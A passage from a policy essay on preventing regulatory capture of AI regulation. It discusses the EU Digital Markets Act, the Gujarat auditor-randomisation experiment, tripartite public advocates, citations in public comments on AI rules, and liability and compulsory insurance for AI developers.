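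In its first formal review, on 28 April 2026, the Commission found the DMA "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendments. The Commission enforces the law itself, so its admissions are more informative than its verdict. It conceded that some gatekeepers had chosen approaches that could delay or limit the law's effect, and it recorded complaints about "malicious and/or formalistic compliance". Four of its seven formal investigations were still open. *Two years of DMA* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted faster and stronger enforcement. *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, blames lax enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance.

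The DMA thus addresses entry-barrier capture well but corrosive capture poorly. It binds only seven companies, which gives each a strong reason to resist it, and much of its enforcement takes place in private discussions between those companies and one regulator. Some gatekeepers have asked the EU to abolish or substantially change the law.

The law also applies to AI only in limited ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers, and the DMA does not require anyone to test a model for dangers. But the law can address large technology firms' control over what AI developers need. In November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on rival AI services' access to Android and rivals' access to Google's search data.

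### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rules that bind only the largest firms achieve little if nobody can tell whether those firms comply. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has an incentive to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to remove that incentive in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

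Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors already had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while properly measuring a typical textile plant's pollution cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

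The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
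4. In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution below the legal limit when a repeat measurement found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

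About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for the worst offenders, and those plants now had reason to expect that it would find out how much they polluted.

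Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, though they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments had an effect of their own. They thought the parts depended on each other. Repeat measurements do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover an honest audit.

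### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and the experiment suggests that the usual remedies may not be enough. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, yet more than a quarter of the audits were false. An audit duty like the one in Illinois could also produce false audits if each developer picks its auditor and negotiates the fee.

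The remedy is harder to transfer, because the experiment depended on a definite measurement. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer has done enough to prevent a model from helping with a cyberattack. A regulator could still recheck some claims, such as that a test result is reproducible or that the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy. Bonuses for accuracy would make sense for those claims but not for overall judgements of risk.

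Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, while only a few companies make frontier models and only a few organisations can evaluate them. Random assignment stops an auditor from competing for a client's next contract, but it does not undo friendships or shared investors, which are the main complaint about the evaluation group METR's ties to Anthropic. The Gujarat plants cleaned up because they feared closure. The Illinois law's maximum fine of $3 million would be a much weaker threat to a company with billions in revenue, even if every audit were accurate.

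This design mainly addresses corrosive capture, since a strict rule becomes weak if nobody reports violations truthfully. It does not prevent companies from influencing the standard that auditors apply. It also does not reduce the fixed cost of an audit, but central payment would let legislators finance the fund through a levy on revenue. Each developer's share of the cost would then grow with its size, and a small company would pay little for the same audit.

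### A funded opponent inside the process

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator that cooperates with companies often gets better results than one that prosecutes every violation, but that close cooperation also makes capture easier. Their solution, which they called tripartism, gives a public interest group the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The regulator can still make reasonable deals, but the group can monitor them and object.

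Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies might also capture the public interest group, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role and replace one that had become too friendly with the industry. Critics worry instead that a zealous group will block sensible agreements.

The closest thing to tripartism in practice is the consumer advocate in American utility regulation. Most states have a public office, with its own lawyers and economists, that represents households when a commission sets electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in a 2014 study that commissions in states with such an office allowed electricity companies a lower return on their shareholders' investment. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that Florida's advocate negotiated most of the state's electricity price cuts directly with the companies, which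 received looser accounting rules in exchange. The political scientist William Gormley concluded in the 1980s that ordinary citizens' groups mainly influenced simple issues, while publicly funded advocates also influenced technical ones.

Gormley's distinction matters for AI, where most of the issues are technical. But the evidence on prices is a correlation, and states that create an advocate may already have commissions that favour consumers. Lower returns can also harm the public, since a company that earns too little may neglect its network. An electricity advocate has one fairly clear aim, whereas the public has an interest both in safe AI and in competition to supply it. A group that campaigns against catastrophic risk might welcome a rule that small developers could not afford, so AI regulation would need at least two advocates, one for safety and one for small developers and their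 customers.

### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

Outside groups already take part in American rulemaking through public comments, which agencies must invite and consider before they issue a rule. According to one theory of capture, companies win this stage by supplying more technical information than anyone else can. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of that theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026.

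The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed very short comments, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. When they checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, it had found 90% of the sentences that cited a source, and 82% of those it extracted were correct.

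| Type of commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

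Many commenters cited their own work, and businesses were not unusual in doing so. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a way to capture AI regulators through information. Their data on who supplies citations reasonably supports this, but citation counts are weak evidence of influence. The study could not measure whether any agency changed a rule, and research on other federal rules has found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have more effect on the final text. The business category also covers companies of every kind, so it does not isolate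 the largest AI developers. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers" because these groups draw on varied sources, but an organisation can cite varied sources and still select only those that support its position.

The study also helps show what a funded advocate would add. Independent groups already produce written evidence without public money, but they lack the other things tripartism would give them, such as a developer's unpublished test results, a seat in private negotiations and the right to sue if an agency fails to act. Consumer groups, for example, had no seat on the committee that advised on Virginia's privacy law.

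Tripartism could work against both kinds of capture, since a safety advocate would resist weak rules and an advocate for small developers would resist barriers to entry. It does not settle who would appoint the advocates and pay them. If an advocate depended on donations, an AI company could become one of its donors, as Amazon did with the privacy group that advised Virginia's legislators. A fixed public budget would reduce that risk, but hostile legislators could easily close the advocate's office by cutting it.

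### Liability for harm

Liability requires a company to pay for the damage it causes. Some opponents of AI audits, including Erickson, prefer it because its cost grows with the harm rather than the paperwork. A small company whose product hurts nobody would owe nothing, while one with a billion users would face claims on that scale.

The economic case for liability is simple. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident that does harm H is p(x), which falls as x rises. If the company must pay for all the harm, its expected cost is

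x + p(x)H.

A company that is liable for the harm it causes will keep spending on precautions until another dollar spent saves less than a dollar in expected damages, which is also the best level of spending for society. No official has to decide which precautions are worthwhile, so companies have no official to capture.

That result fails when the company cannot pay. If its assets A are smaller than H, bankruptcy limits its loss, so it weighs precautions against p(x)A instead. For example, a precaution might cost $60 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1% (invented figures). A company that could pay the full damages would buy it, because it would save an expected $100 million. A company with assets of $2 billion would not, because it would save only $20 million. Liability alone therefore restrains Google more than a thinly financed start-up with an equally dangerous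 model. This is the opposite of an entry barrier, but it could leave the public less safe. No company could pay for the worst accidents that Amodei and others fear.

Claimants must also prove that the company's product caused their loss. This may be manageable when a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice. It is much harder when a criminal used several tools to plan an attack and could have found the same instructions in a library. The developer holds most of the records that would settle whether its product caused the loss, though the developer of an open model may have none. Under strict liability, victims need not show that the company was careless, but they must still prove causation.

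Liability does not always spare small firms either. A start-up that wins in court still has to pay its lawyers. Many websites kept using Google after the GDPR, and business customers who fear lawsuits over AI might similarly choose the largest developer because it could afford to compensate them.

### Insurers as regulators

Compulsory insurance would deal with insolvency, because the insurer would pay up to the limit of the policy. It might also reduce accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects cases in which insurers inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research to avoid claims. Such an insurer has its own money at stake when it audits a firm, an incentive similar to the one that bonuses had to create in the Gujarat experiment.

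But insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, since someone else will pay for the damage, and insurers do not always offset this effect. Trout cites cases in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to fill in checklists and hide information to avoid liability. He thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

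Trout doubts that the market would produce suitable insurance on its own. He proposes that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to attract customers and could gather information about the whole industry. However, a new frontier developer would then need cover from an insurer owned by its established rivals, which is the same danger as in a FINRA for AI. A government could reduce this danger by requiring the mutual to accept every applicant on published terms.

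Insurers would lobby too. Trout counts their lobbying for stricter safety rules among the ways they reduce losses, and this could make them a useful counterweight to developers. But they would also profit from a requirement to buy insurance, whether or not it made anyone safer, and they would have reason to ask for low limits on what victims can claim, which would also help developers.

Liability reduces the risk of capture in a regulatory agency because judges and juries decide each case and have little continuing contact with companies. It also avoids much of the fixed cost of an audit. Corrosive capture can still occur in the legislature, which can cap damages or exempt developers in a single clause. The Illinois liability shield that OpenAI supported would have been one such exemption. If the largest developers fear lawsuits more than audits, they have the most reason to lobby against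 liability.
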